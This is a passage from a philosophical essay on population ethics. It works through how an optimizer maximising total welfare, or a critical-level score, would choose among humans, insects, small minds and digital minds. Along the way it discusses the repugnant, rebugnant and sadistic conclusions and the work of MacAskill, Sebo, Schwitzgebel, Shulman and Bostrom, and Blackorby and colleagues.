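A very small difference between two kinds of life is enough to make the optimizer create only one of them. Suppose a second kind of life follows the same logarithmic curve as in the running example but needs 1% fewer resources to subsist. The optimizer creates about 372 billion lives of the second kind and none of the first. Splitting the resources evenly would have preserved the first kind and reduced total welfare by half a percent, but a total-welfare objective gives the optimizer no reason to accept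 even that reduction.

Some corner solutions are ordinary. In the climate case that Budolfson and Spears discuss, the corner is to cut emissions about as fast as is politically feasible. But for an optimizer that can design minds, the corner could be a kind of life that nobody has thought of. If the most efficient kind has a small mind and correspondingly low welfare, the optimizer could select a Z world after all.

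The corner argument assumes that the kinds of life don't affect one another and that they compete for one resource. If humans live better with dogs, the ratio for humans depends on the number of dogs, and a mixture may be best. With two scarce resources, say energy and rare metals, the best world may contain two kinds, one that uses little energy and another that uses little metal. But a linear problem that has a solution never needs more kinds than there are scarce resources, so the best world would probably still contain only a few.

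The philosopher William MacAskill reaches the same result in *The Saturation View*, a draft that the research organisation Forethought published in April 2026. He calls it the monoculture recommendation. Given fixed resources for creating lives, no population is better than one made up only of identical copies of a small number of beings. He expects that digital minds could make this a real option, because a civilization could search for the designs that produce welfare most efficiently and then copy them perfectly in enormous numbers. Some people call this "tiling the universe with hedonium".

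MacAskill also gives an argument that doesn't depend on adding up welfare. He imagines a world called Variety, in which a vast number of very different individuals all lead very good lives, though some are a little better off than others. In Homogeneity, a world of the same size, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would make that world better, since some would gain and nobody would lose. The improved world would have the same number of people at the same welfare level as Homogeneity, so if only welfare levels matter, the two are equally good. Homogeneity must then be better than the original Variety. The argument applies to nearly all prominent views in population ethics, including the average view and critical-level views.

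MacAskill finds this hard to believe. Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he accounts for the effects of variety, such as exploration and learning, and this is his reply to the suggestion that we value variety only for those effects. An optimizer would account for them too, because if contact with different kinds of people makes lives better, that improvement is already part of their welfare levels. It would remove only the variety that adds less welfare than the same resources could produce in another way. MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney developed a remedy in which additional lives count for less the more they resemble existing lives.

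Maximizing total welfare is more likely to produce a monoculture than a world like Z. Z requires that the lives producing the most welfare per unit of resources be barely worth living, whereas a monoculture requires only that one kind of life be slightly more efficient than the rest, and those lives could be excellent. Russell's point about unconstrained variables applies here, because total welfare doesn't depend on variety as such, and supporting less efficient lives uses resources that the most efficient kind could turn into more welfare.

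The same reasoning applies to individuals who already exist. In the running example, someone with a hundred times the resources needed for subsistence has a welfare level of 4.6, and those resources could instead support about 37 lives at level 1. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one participant says that total utilitarians with fixed resources would favour killing the people who are least efficient at turning resources into happiness, to make room for more efficient ones. Another replies that the calculation must include the effects on everyone else. If people lived in constant fear of replacement, a consistent total utilitarian would probably oppose the policy. This is a good reply for a human society, but it is weaker against an optimizer that can replace a whole population at once, or create successors who don't mind being replaced, as the first participant also suggests.

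### The very repugnant conclusion

The total view has an implication that many people find harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion. In *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, Armstrong compares a world of very happy people with one in which a much larger number of people suffer and everyone else has a life barely worth living. On the total view, the second world can be better. MacAskill states more exactly that for any population of extraordinarily good lives, any number n and any negative welfare level z, there is a better population consisting of n lives at level z and sufficiently many barely worthwhile lives.

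In the running example, ten billion people at level 4.6 have a total welfare of 4.6 × 10¹⁰. A second world has 20 billion people at level −5, who contribute −10¹¹, and 15 trillion people at level 0.01, who contribute 1.5 × 10¹¹, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁰. The total view therefore ranks the second world higher, even though 20 billion people in it are suffering and everyone in the first has an excellent life.

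An optimizer would not necessarily create those 20 billion people, because leaving them out would raise the total by 10¹¹ and free the resources they use. If it can leave them out without affecting anyone else, then whenever the world with the suffering lives is feasible, so is a better world without them. A reader of Armstrong's post calls the comparison a false dichotomy because a utilitarian would choose a third world in which more people are happy. The reader is right about what an optimizer would select if that third world is feasible, but this doesn't undermine the ranking, since the total view still places the world with the suffering people above the happy world in the original comparison.

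Preventing suffering may not be feasible if it comes from the same process that produces the good lives. Suppose the optimizer in the running example finds a new process that uses 2 × c₀ of resources per individual instead of 2.72 × c₀. Nine out of ten individuals still have a welfare level of 1, but one in ten has a level of −1, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Ten such lives have a total welfare of 8 and use 20 × c₀, which is 0.4 per unit of c₀, compared with 0.37 for the old process. The optimizer therefore chooses the new process and creates 500 billion individuals, of whom 50 billion have lives worse than nothing. It would choose this process as long as fewer than about 13% of the lives had a welfare level of −1. If a test could identify those lives beforehand using few enough resources, the optimizer would use it and none of them would exist.

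## Small animals and minimal minds

A life barely worth living can be a human life with little good in it or the full life of a being capable of little, such as an ant that has everything an ant can use. Both add the same amount to total welfare, but they may require very different amounts of resources, so an optimizer is much more likely to create the one that requires less.

Meagre human lives are usually a poor use of resources. In the running example, a human at welfare level 0.01 needs 1.01 times c₀, the resources required for subsistence, and nearly all of that only raises the life to zero. This gives about 0.01 units of welfare per c₀, compared with 0.37 at the optimal share. An optimizer that could create only humans would avoid such lives, unless humans needed almost no resources to stay alive. A small mind can have a low welfare level without this waste, because it may need very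 few resources to stay alive. So if the third premise is true, and meagre or small lives yield the most welfare per unit of resource, it is probably because small minds do.

### Haydn and the oyster

A world of small minds may not be repugnant in the way that Parfit's Z is, because nobody in it goes without things they could have enjoyed. An ant, for example, could not have enjoyed Mozart's music.

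The British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart raised a version of this issue within a single life. Kraut (2017) recounts in *Oysters and Experience Machines* that McTaggart compared a human life with an "oyster-like" one that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, however good the human life was. Crisp (1997) has a similar case in *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism*, in a passage that BLTC Research reproduces. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn writes wonderful music, is cheerful and popular, and dies at 77. The oyster feels only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a person "floating very drunk in a warm bath", but the angel will make its life as long as you like.

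Many people would still choose Haydn's life, even though the oyster isn't deprived, since it has all that an oyster could want. They seem to think that no amount of mild pleasure adds up to what Haydn had. The same thought applies to a world of ants. Filling Z with small minds therefore removes one reason to find it repugnant, that its inhabitants are deprived, but leaves the reason Parfit cared about most, that the best things in life are lost.

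Kraut rejects McTaggart's thesis and considers four explanations of why it is wrong. First, the oyster has no conception of itself as something that lasts, so perhaps the goods it has at different times never add up to more good over time. Second, its pleasure might stop being good for it after some days or years. Third, each further day might add less than the day before, so that the total approaches a limit and never passes it. Kraut prefers the fourth explanation, that some human goods are of a higher order, and enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. Similarly, he says, a student who writes many C papers is inferior to one who writes fewer A papers.

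Only the fourth explanation clearly applies to populations. The others limit how much good a single oyster can have, and an optimizer could get around that limit by creating a new oyster whenever the old one's pleasures began to lose value. The fourth covers any number of oysters, but it is close to Parfit's claim about the best things in life and faces the same difficulty with gradual sequences. Kraut offers no deeper reason for it because he thinks our experience of both kinds of good makes the ranking self-evident. I put less weight on that experience than Kraut does, because we know mild pleasure only as humans feel it and none of us has lived through thousands of years of it.

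### The rebugnant conclusion

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2023) extends Parfit's problem from humans to other species. He assumes classical utilitarianism, which combines the total view with the claims that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that the right action is the one with the best consequences. He adopts this theory for simplicity and thinks most people should follow a more pluralistic one in practice. He also makes three empirical assumptions: that many kinds of beings might be sentient (capable of welfare), that those with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare, and that our priorities should take account of how tractable a problem is and what indirect effects our solutions have.

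Sebo compares a small human population with high average welfare to a large ant population with low but positive average welfare. His "rebugnant conclusion" is that if we have to choose between them, and the ants would experience more pleasure in total, then we should bring about the ants, other things being equal.

We would face the small-animal version of the Repugnant Conclusion in practice only if we had to choose between a small population of large animals and a large population of small ones, the small animals had less welfare on average but more in total, and their welfare was positive. Sebo thinks we don't face such a choice for now, because every realistic option involves a mixture of large and small animals with good and bad lives. An optimizer that controls a fixed stock of resources would always face it, because whatever supports a human could support ants instead.

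Sebo has two other replies. One is that we know how to create more humans and give them good lives, but not how to do this for insects. The other is that helping humans now could do more for total welfare than helping insects, because humanity may have to survive and prosper if anyone is to create large happy populations in the far future. He finds both plausible but not decisive, because our knowledge and power may grow. They are weaker still for a powerful optimizer, which may already know how to make small animals happy and may not need humanity's help.

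In theory, Sebo accepts the repugnant conclusion. One could avoid it by giving up one of the three parts of classical utilitarianism, but he considers that worse. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that self-interest, speciesism and insensitivity to large numbers would make this one seem implausible even if it were correct. These biases show only that our intuition could be wrong. Speciesism can't explain why people recoil from Parfit's original Z, where everyone is human.

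Sebo cites an informal estimate that there are 10²³ to 10²⁴ neurons on Earth. On that estimate, most are spread about evenly among small land arthropods, fish and nematodes, or perhaps most are in nematodes alone, which are microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each. Eight billion humans, with some 86 billion neurons each, have about 7 × 10²⁰, less than 1% of the total. But Sebo doubts that the capacity for welfare is a simple function of neuron counts.

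*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026) reaches a similar result from insects alone. It combines the principle that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain with the assumption that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are roughly 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count for about as much as ten trillion humans. The paper calls the assumption "not unreasonable", which is a much weaker claim than that evidence supports the figure.

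Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong defend only the conditional claim that if certain common ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves far less priority than it gets. In their 2025 draft, they took no stand on whether to accept that result or reject the principles. In the published version, one leans towards accepting the result and the other towards replacing or qualifying the principles.

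Both think Sebo may not follow his principles far enough. In his later book *The Moral Circle*, he recommends making some sacrifices for nonhumans while still meeting our own needs, and they ask why his principles would let us assume that we should meet our own needs. Sebo appeals to our special relationships, to our greater ability to help those near us, and to the need for humanity to develop before it can do much for others. An optimizer with a total-welfare objective would respond to these considerations only to the extent that they affected total welfare.

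### The break-even rule

We can now give the optimizer in the running example a second kind of life to choose from. Suppose that a small mind can subsist on 10⁻⁶ × c₀, a millionth of what a human needs, and that its welfare is

w(c) = 10⁻⁴ × ln(c / (10⁻⁶ × c₀))

The best share is again e times the amount needed for subsistence, or about 2.72 × 10⁻⁶ × c₀, and it gives each small mind a welfare level of 0.0001. Ten thousand small minds have as much welfare as one human at level 1 and use a hundredth of the resources, so they yield 100 times as much welfare per unit of resource. The optimizer gives all resources to the most efficient kind of life, so it creates about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ small minds and no humans. Total welfare rises from 3.7 × 10¹¹ to 3.7 × 10¹³.

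More generally, suppose a small mind costs a fraction *a* of what a human costs and has a fraction *b* of a human's welfare. It then yields *b/a* times as much welfare per unit of resource. Small minds win when *b* is larger than *a*, that is, when welfare falls by a smaller factor than cost. If we keep the cost at a millionth and vary the welfare, we get the following:

| Small mind's welfare (human = 1) | Welfare per unit of resource (human = 1) | The optimizer creates |
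|---|---:|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ small minds |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ small minds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | either kind, or any mixture |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 368 billion humans |

All these parameters are illustrative. Nobody has measured welfare per unit of resources for an ant, a nematode or a human, so we don't know which row is closest to the truth.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that vast numbers of tiny minds give the greatest total welfare if welfare grows more slowly than the resources required as minds get larger, while a few giant minds do if it grows faster. Minds of human size would be best only if this relationship had a threshold or a kink near our own scale. They argue that this would be a suspicious coincidence, though it might be less surprising if the concept of welfare is itself anchored in human experience. Even if our size were ideal,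 the structure of our brains would not be, since much of the cortex processes high-resolution vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

In the running example, cutting the resources a mind uses a millionfold cuts its welfare only ten-thousandfold, so each unit of resources produces 100 times as much welfare. If this pattern continued, another millionfold cut would make minds another 100 times as efficient. The optimizer would then keep shrinking them, like the faces in Yudkowsky's example, until it reached the minimal mind, the smallest system with any positive welfare. The objective sets no minimum welfare above zero, either for one species or for all species, so the edge is the point at which welfare becomes positive.

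How simple a mind can be and still have welfare depends on what welfare consists of. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, when specified precisely enough to apply to computers, appear to allow extremely minimal implementations. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, a program might have it by preferring that there be at least fourteen stars. Some preference theories exclude preferences that are unreasonable or that the subject doesn't endorse, so they would require a more complex mind.

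### Early deaths and yayflies

The small minds in the example have positive welfare whenever they get enough resources, but actual insects may not. Many insects have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, a strategy biologists call r-selection. If an early death is painful and the life before it is too short to contain much pleasure, most of these lives may have negative welfare. Suppose an insect has 100 young, and 98 of them die early with a welfare level of −1 each. The two survivors would each need a level above 49 to make the total positive.

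Sebo gives this as a reason to think that large populations of small animals are more likely to have negative welfare. The strength of that reason depends largely on when sentience begins. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch counts adult insects, but not larvae, as candidates for sentience, because the central complex, a brain structure, isn't fully developed in larvae. If larvae feel nothing, their deaths don't reduce total welfare.

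If wild insects do have negative welfare, the optimizer would redesign them or prevent them from existing, rather than fill the world with them.

*Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) discusses such a redesign from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*. A character has altered a species of gnat so that the adults, called yayflies, can't eat, search for food or avoid predators. They can only fly towards the horizon in intense joy for a few hours, and they die before the joy wears off. Each leaves the cocoon already pregnant with hundreds of eggs, and the system sustains itself at sea. This design may not get rid of early deaths, because if every fly lays hundreds of eggs and the population is stable, only about one egg per fly can produce another mother. An optimizer would presumably have them lay fewer eggs.

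Schwitzgebel supposes that a yayfly's life contains a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime, and that the resources that sustain one human for a day could produce 100 million yayflies. The resources for a human life of 100,000 days would then produce ten trillion yayflies, with as much pleasure as ten million human lifetimes. Even if the chance that yayflies are sentient were only 0.1%, their expected pleasure would equal that of ten thousand human lifetimes (Schwitzgebel writes a thousand, but his figures multiply to ten thousand). This is an instance of what Sebo calls Pascal's bugging.

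The resource estimate is optimistic. Schwitzgebel points out that 100 million flies weigh about as much as one large human, but the system would have to regrow that mass every day. Still, the flies could need a thousand times the resources he supposes and produce ten thousand times as much pleasure as the human. The figure of one millionth matters just as much, and there is less evidence for it.

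Schwitzgebel argues that if classical utilitarianism is correct and yayflies are as happy as the novel says, producing them in huge numbers would be a greater achievement than anything we could realistically do for ordinary humans. He invites readers who reject this conclusion to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. One commenter replies that giving up the whole theory isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, since anyone who thinks that pleasure is part of welfare, that promoting welfare is important, and that more is better will still reach it.

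### Digital minds

Another character in Beauman's novel proposes modelling a yayfly's mind on a computer instead and multiplying the intensity of its pleasure by a trillion trillion trillion trillion. We have no idea whether changing a variable would change what such a program felt, if it felt anything. But if it did, a small mind that takes few resources to run could have a life that is more than barely worthwhile.

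In *The Repugnant Conclusion and Strong AI*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2018) makes a related point about software. He first imagines a program that achieves a minimal level of human-like flourishing. We could run vast numbers of copies, each far more cheaply than we can support a human, so a utilitarian might reduce the human population to the number needed to look after the machines. This outcome is a software version of Z. But Pruss expects that if we could create such programs, we could probably also create highly flourishing ones, such as a program that enjoys the best of classical music and wants nothing more. Average welfare could then rise along with the total.

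Pruss still finds the result repugnant, even though he has supposed that the lives are excellent. He objects to the monoculture, in which our highest moral duty would be to service a single program and run it on as many machines as possible. He considers the reply that identical copies count only once, but thinks a little variation between the lives would make them count separately.

He sees three plausible ways out. Deep differences between lives might be very valuable, it might be wrong to produce persons as software, or conscious software might be impossible. In the comments, the philosopher Brian Cutter objects that the wrongness of producing such persons doesn't settle which world is better, because we can imagine that both worlds arose by chance. That wrongness also wouldn't restrain an optimizer whose only instruction is to maximize total welfare.

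Shulman and Bostrom give more reasons to expect efficient digital minds. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. Digital minds might need much less energy than we do. If the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many years of life. Designers could also create digital minds without the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures.

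Shulman and Bostrom argue that designed minds might feel pleasures more intense than any we can feel. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a fire within moments, but it gains far less from any single meal or mating, so natural selection favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. A designer would not face that constraint. The argument is speculative, as they say, but it suggests that human happiness is not close to the maximum.

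Reducing the resources a mind needs and increasing its capacity for welfare have different effects on the welfare level of the optimal life. Suppose the optimizer in the running example can also create a digital mind that subsists on a thousandth of c₀ and has ten times a human's welfare at any given multiple of its subsistence requirement. It yields 10,000 times as much welfare per unit of resource as a human, compared with 100 times for the small mind. The optimizer now creates about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ digital minds, each at level 10, which is more than twice the welfare of a human with a hundred times the resources needed to subsist. The third premise is then false, and the optimizer creates a monoculture of excellent lives instead of Z.

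Sebo thinks that the best future population is probably either many more beings much smaller than us or far fewer beings much larger than us. The digital minds in this example are a third possibility, since they outnumber the humans and are happier. An optimizer's choice among these would depend on the same unmeasured ratio.

In each case, humans get nothing, though supporting them would take very few resources. Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, which a total utilitarian should find about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. In the running example, the human share would support a million people, each with a hundred times the resources needed for subsistence. A utilitarian who is unsure of the theory, or who has to live with people who reject it, has good reason to accept the compromise, but an optimizer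 whose only objective is total welfare would still give the last 0.01% to the super-beneficiaries.

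## Critical-level views

In the running example, an optimizer with a total-welfare objective creates small minds because every life above zero adds something to the sum, however little. The simplest repair is to demand more of a life before it counts as a gain. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount α, the critical level, from the welfare of each life and adds up what is left:

Score = (w₁ − α) + (w₂ − α) + … + (w_N − α) = Σ (wᵢ − α)

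Adding a life with welfare above α improves the world, adding one at α makes no difference, and adding one below α makes the world worse, even if that life is worth living. When α = 0, the formula is the total-welfare objective. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984) introduced this family of objectives in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*.

### Why the level is above zero

A positive α is mainly meant to avoid the repugnant conclusion. With α = 3, a trillion lives at level 0.01 score about −3 trillion, and adding more such lives lowers the score further, so no number of them can outrank ten billion people at level 4.6. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson cite a more general result in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001). Given some basic assumptions, any ranking that doesn't favour inequality and never has a positive critical level implies the repugnant conclusion.

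A positive critical level can also avoid a verdict that many people find wrong in a case of Parfit's that they discuss. A parent can spend resources on a disabled child, which gives the parent a welfare level of 6 and the child 5. Or the parent can have a second child and spend the resources there, which gives the parent 6, the disabled child 0 and the second child 6. The total view prefers the second option, 12 to 11. With a critical level of α, the scores are 11 − 2α for the first option and 12 − 3α for the second, so the first is better whenever α is above 1.

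Blackorby and colleagues also have an argument for using the same α in every world. Suppose some people leave Earth, settle on a distant planet and lose all contact. It seems the settlers should be able to judge their options without knowing how many people live on Earth or how those people are doing. If the rest of the population is irrelevant in this way, and adding a life at level α to one population makes no difference, then adding such a life to any other population makes no difference either. An optimizer with this objective can therefore ignore everyone its choices don't affect.

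None of these arguments tells us how high α should be.

### The running example with a critical level

The optimizer again divides R equally among N lives. One more life now adds w(c) − α to the score instead of w(c), and it still costs the others about c × w′(c), so the optimizer stops where

w(c) − α = c × w′(c)

With the logarithmic curve, the right side is always 1, so the selected welfare level is 1 + α and each life gets e^(1+α) times the subsistence share.

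| Critical level α | Share of each (× c₀) | Lives | Welfare level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.72 | 368 billion | 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 135 billion | 2 |
| **3** | **54.6** | **18.3 billion** | **4** |
| 5 | 403 | 2.5 billion | 6 |
| 10 | 59,900 | 16.7 million | 11 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 758 | 21 |

With α = 3, the optimizer creates about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ lives at level 4. This is close to what our imagined author wanted, and α = 3.6 would give the ten billion people, each with a hundred times the subsistence share. Total welfare at α = 3 is a fifth of what the same resources could produce, which a total utilitarian would consider a great waste.

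Each one-unit increase in α divides the optimal population by e. At α = 20, fewer than a thousand people share resources that could keep a trillion alive. Above α = 27.6, the best world is empty, because even one person with all the resources would fall below the critical level.

A positive critical level also gives an optimum when welfare is the square root of c, where the total view had none. The condition becomes √c − α = √c/2, so the selected welfare level is 2α. With α = 3 and a trillion units of resource, the optimizer creates about 28 billion lives at level 6. Each life adds its welfare minus α to the total, so whatever the curve, an optimizer that can leave out a life without affecting others will not create one below α.

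### Lives just above the level

The repugnant conclusion recurs for lives just above the critical level. If that level is 3, ten billion people at level 13.8 count 10.8 each, for a total score of 1.08 × 10¹¹. A life at 3.01 counts 0.01, so a population of more than about 11 trillion such lives ranks higher.

How bad this is depends on what a life at level 3 is like. In the running example, such a life takes about 20 times the subsistence share, and someone might accept that enough lives slightly above that level can outweigh any smaller number of excellent ones. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, argues that raising the critical level only moves the problem. He considers two lives, one just above the critical level and one just below it, that differ by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. On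 a critical-level view, enough lives of the first kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the second kind are worse than any population of awful lives. The first claim is hard to believe if the critical level is low, and the second is hard to believe if it is high, because the lives just below a high level are good ones.

I think the second claim matters more for an optimizer. The optimizer doesn't have to create any lives below the critical level, but the world already contains an enormous number of them.

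### One level for all species

Even if a single small mind in the running example received all the resources, its welfare would be about 0.004. This is far below 3, so the optimizer creates no small minds.

Even a lower common α of about 0.0005 is enough to make humans the better use of resources. The human optimum is then almost the same as on the total view, with 368 billion lives at a level just above 1.

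But the same α applies to insects that exist without the optimizer's help. With α = 3, a happy insect at level 0.0001 counts as −2.9999. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's figure of 10¹⁹ insects then gives a score of about −3 × 10¹⁹, while the 18 billion humans of the optimum contribute 1.8 × 10¹⁰. Preventing some six billion happy insects, less than one in a billion, would raise the score as much as creating the whole human population. The optimizer would give up creating two humans at level 4 to prevent one happy insect.

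So small animals dominate the calculation here as they do on the total view, but with the sign reversed. On the total view, their numbers made up for how little each one adds. Here each one subtracts about 3, almost regardless of its welfare. An insect in bliss at 0.004 and an insect in misery at −0.004 count nearly the same, so the optimizer has very little reason to make insects happier and a very strong reason to have fewer of them.

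A lower α doesn't solve this. With α = 0.0005 each happy insect counts as −0.0004, and 10¹⁹ of them still outweigh the 368 billion humans by a factor of about ten thousand.

Killing an insect that has begun its life gains nothing in itself. Blackorby and colleagues apply their principles to complete lives, so on that reading death shortens a life but doesn't remove it from the count. The gain comes from preventing births, whether by sterilizing insects, destroying their habitat or killing them before they breed. If larvae aren't sentient, killing them would also work, since no life that counts would have begun.

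### A level for each species

An author who notices this may want to give insects a lower critical level than humans. In *Pigs and guinea pigs*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) had already applied their view to farm and laboratory animals. They started from the fact that most of these animals exist only because people use them. If we eat less meat there will be fewer cattle, so an ethical theory needs a criterion for when a world with fewer cattle is better. They found that even where using animals is morally acceptable, an unregulated market produces too many food animals and research that relies too heavily on animals. They recommended "bills of rights" for farm animals and standards for research. A critical level helps show why such rules are needed, since a farmer who saves money by spending less on each animal may push its welfare below that level, and nobody is charged for the loss.

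Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, write the objective for two species as

Σ (human welfare − α_h) + Σ (animal welfare − α_a)

They report that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson later set the critical level for humans (α_h) above the one for animals (α_a), on the grounds that humans can care about their past and future as parts of one integrated life, while mice, rats and fish cannot.

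A natural way to carry this out is to scale the level to what each species is capable of. The small mind gets a ten-thousandth of a human's welfare at any given multiple of its subsistence cost, so its critical level would be 0.0003 instead of 3. Its contribution to the score is then

10⁻⁴ × [ln(c / (10⁻⁶ × c₀)) − 3]

The bracket has the same form as for humans. The best share is again 54.6 times the subsistence cost, which gives each small mind a welfare of 0.0004 and a contribution of 0.0001. The resources support 1.8 × 10¹⁶ of them, for a score of 1.8 × 10¹², against 1.8 × 10¹⁰ for humans. Small minds again have the same 100-to-1 advantage, because scaling the level multiplies a species' whole contribution by its capacity without changing its costs. The optimizer therefore creates only small minds, which are doing well by the standards of their kind.

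In *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, O'Brien (2024) calls this ratio a species' efficiency of welfare production and gives mice as a purely illustrative example of a possible winner. With scaled levels, the species that wins on the total view also wins here, as long as the species' welfare curves have the same shape.

In the running example, the optimizer chooses humans once α_a exceeds about 0.00076, two and a half times the scaled value. But at that level, adding a happy insect with welfare 0.0001 again counts as a loss. Setting α_a = 0 removes the loss but gives the optimizer the same reason to create small minds as the total view does.

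Cato and Ishida prove a general version of this dilemma. Their "animal repugnant conclusion" is that for any population of happy humans, however well off, some population of animals with barely worthwhile lives is better. Their "animal sadistic conclusion" is that one human life of suffering can be better than any sufficiently large number of worthwhile animal lives. If the two levels differ and neither is negative, the view avoids one of these conclusions exactly when it implies the other. In *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, Williamson (2021) had argued that a common level and a species-relative one both lead to serious objections, and took this as a reason to reject the view.

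Cato and Ishida are also unconvinced that a greater capacity should mean a higher critical level. They imagine the Eloi, humans with much lower cognitive capacity than ours. If the critical level rises with capacity, then at some mediocre welfare level, adding an Eloi improves the world but adding one of us makes it worse. They find this implausible and think it more plausible that the human critical level is the lower one, so they would rather accept the animal sadistic conclusion. An optimizer with such critical levels would count any insect whose welfare is below α_a as a loss and would again gain by preventing its existence.

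They also examine a ranking that compares the human parts of two worlds first and uses the animals only to break ties. It avoids both conclusions, but they call it speciesist. An optimizer that follows it would create the 18 billion humans and leave something for insects only if humans had no use for it. It would no longer have a reason to sacrifice humans to prevent insects, but it would give up any amount of animal welfare for the smallest gain in the human score.

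### One long life or many short ones

I have assumed so far that a small mind lives for a fixed time, but it can reach level 3 if the optimizer can prolong its life. Suppose each ordinary lifetime is worth 0.0001 and requires resources of 2.72 × 10⁻⁶ × c₀. A small mind that lasts for a million such lifetimes has a welfare of 100 and requires 2.72 × c₀. The objective subtracts 3 only once, so the life counts as 97. The optimizer could also prolong human lives, but the subtraction matters less as lives get longer, and the choice approaches that of the total view, where small minds are 100 times as efficient. The solution is again McTaggart's oyster, which this objective was supposed to exclude.

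The calculation assumes that welfare adds up over time, which many philosophers deny. It also assumes that we can tell where one life ends and the next begins. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley imagines a machine that can replace some of Emile's cells with Leah's. At setting 0 Emile walks out unchanged, and at setting 1,000 the person who walks out is exactly like Leah. Let the critical level α be 4, and suppose that Emile has a welfare of 5 before entering and the person who leaves has a welfare of 4 after. If this is one life, its value is 9 − 4 = 5. If it is two, their total value is (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1. So somewhere between 0 and 1,000, replacing a few more cells removes most of the value, unless identity is a matter of degree.

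Thornley thinks a few cells can't matter that much and concludes that we should prefer the total view. One could close the gap by making a combined life worth 4 less than its parts, but each moment of a life is also a part of it, so each new moment would have to carry a penalty of 4 too. An optimizer that builds digital minds can also set the boundary between lives. It avoids one deduction of α whenever it links two minds just closely enough to count as one life.

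### The sadistic conclusion

The best-known objection to critical-level views is that they imply the sadistic conclusion. Let α be 10. A life at −50 counts as −60. A life at 9 is worth living but counts as −1, so 100 such lives count as −100. If we must add either the one life at −50 or the 100 lives at 9, the view implies that we should add the life at −50. Whenever α is above zero, adding enough lives between zero and α counts as worse than adding any given population of miserable lives.

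Blackorby and colleagues knew this when they defended the view, and they give two replies. The first is that the sadistic conclusion follows from an explicit part of the view, which is that creating a life below the critical level makes the world worse. If we accept that each of the 100 lives makes the world a little worse, it shouldn't surprise us that together they make it a lot worse. But the 100 people are glad to be alive and harm nobody, so it is unclear why their existence would make the world worse, and a critic who denies that it does will not find the reply persuasive.

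They also reply that we needn't worry about the sadistic conclusion if some feasible world has an average welfare above the critical level, because then the best feasible world does too. An optimizer that can add neither group will add neither, since a change of zero is better than −60 or −100. In the running example, it creates only lives at level 1 + α.

This works well for a world of humans, the only kind Blackorby and colleagues consider in the 2001 paper, but badly once the same critical level also applies to happy insects. Insects are so numerous that the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is very close to an insect's, and far below 3. The optimizer therefore faces sadistic trade-offs all the time. With α = 3, a human life at −50 counts as −53 and 18 happy insects count as −54, so the optimizer would create a life of torment if that were the only way to prevent 18 happy insects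 from existing.

Blackorby and colleagues also construct a restricted version of the view that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion. It ranks worlds whose average welfare is above α by the critical-level formula, worlds whose average is between zero and α by that average, and the rest by total welfare. Any world in an earlier group is better than any world in a later one. The settlers on the distant planet would then need to know about Earth, which is why Blackorby and colleagues prefer the unrestricted view. If past and present insects keep the average between zero and α whatever the optimizer does, an optimizer following the restricted view would maximize average welfare.

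### Critical ranges

A single critical level may seem too precise. John Broome describes an intuition that adding a person to the world is "very often ethically neutral" over a range of welfare levels. Critical-range views, like the band that Nebel examined, respond to this intuition by ranking one world above another only if it ranks higher for every α in the range.

Philosophers disagree about what it means when the verdicts conflict. According to Thornley, Broome holds that it is then indeterminate which world is better, while Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that the worlds are on a par, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) show in *The structure of critical sets* that two definitions many people treat as equivalent differ at the edges of the range. When the range runs from 0 to 3 inclusive, adding a life at exactly 3 is an improvement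 if the definition requires the new world to be at least as good on every α. If the definition requires it to be strictly better on every α, the two worlds are not comparable.

With a critical range, preventing a happy insect's life no longer counts as an improvement. If the range runs from 0 to 3, the insect counts as a tiny gain at α = 0 and as a loss of almost 3 at α = 3, so preventing its life makes the world neither better nor worse. But Thornley objects that on critical-range views, lives with nothing good or bad in them can cancel out real goods and bads. If we raise ten billion people from level 4 to level 5 and also add four billion lives at level 0, the score rises by ten billion at α = 0 but falls by two billion at α = 3, so the combined change does not make the world better.

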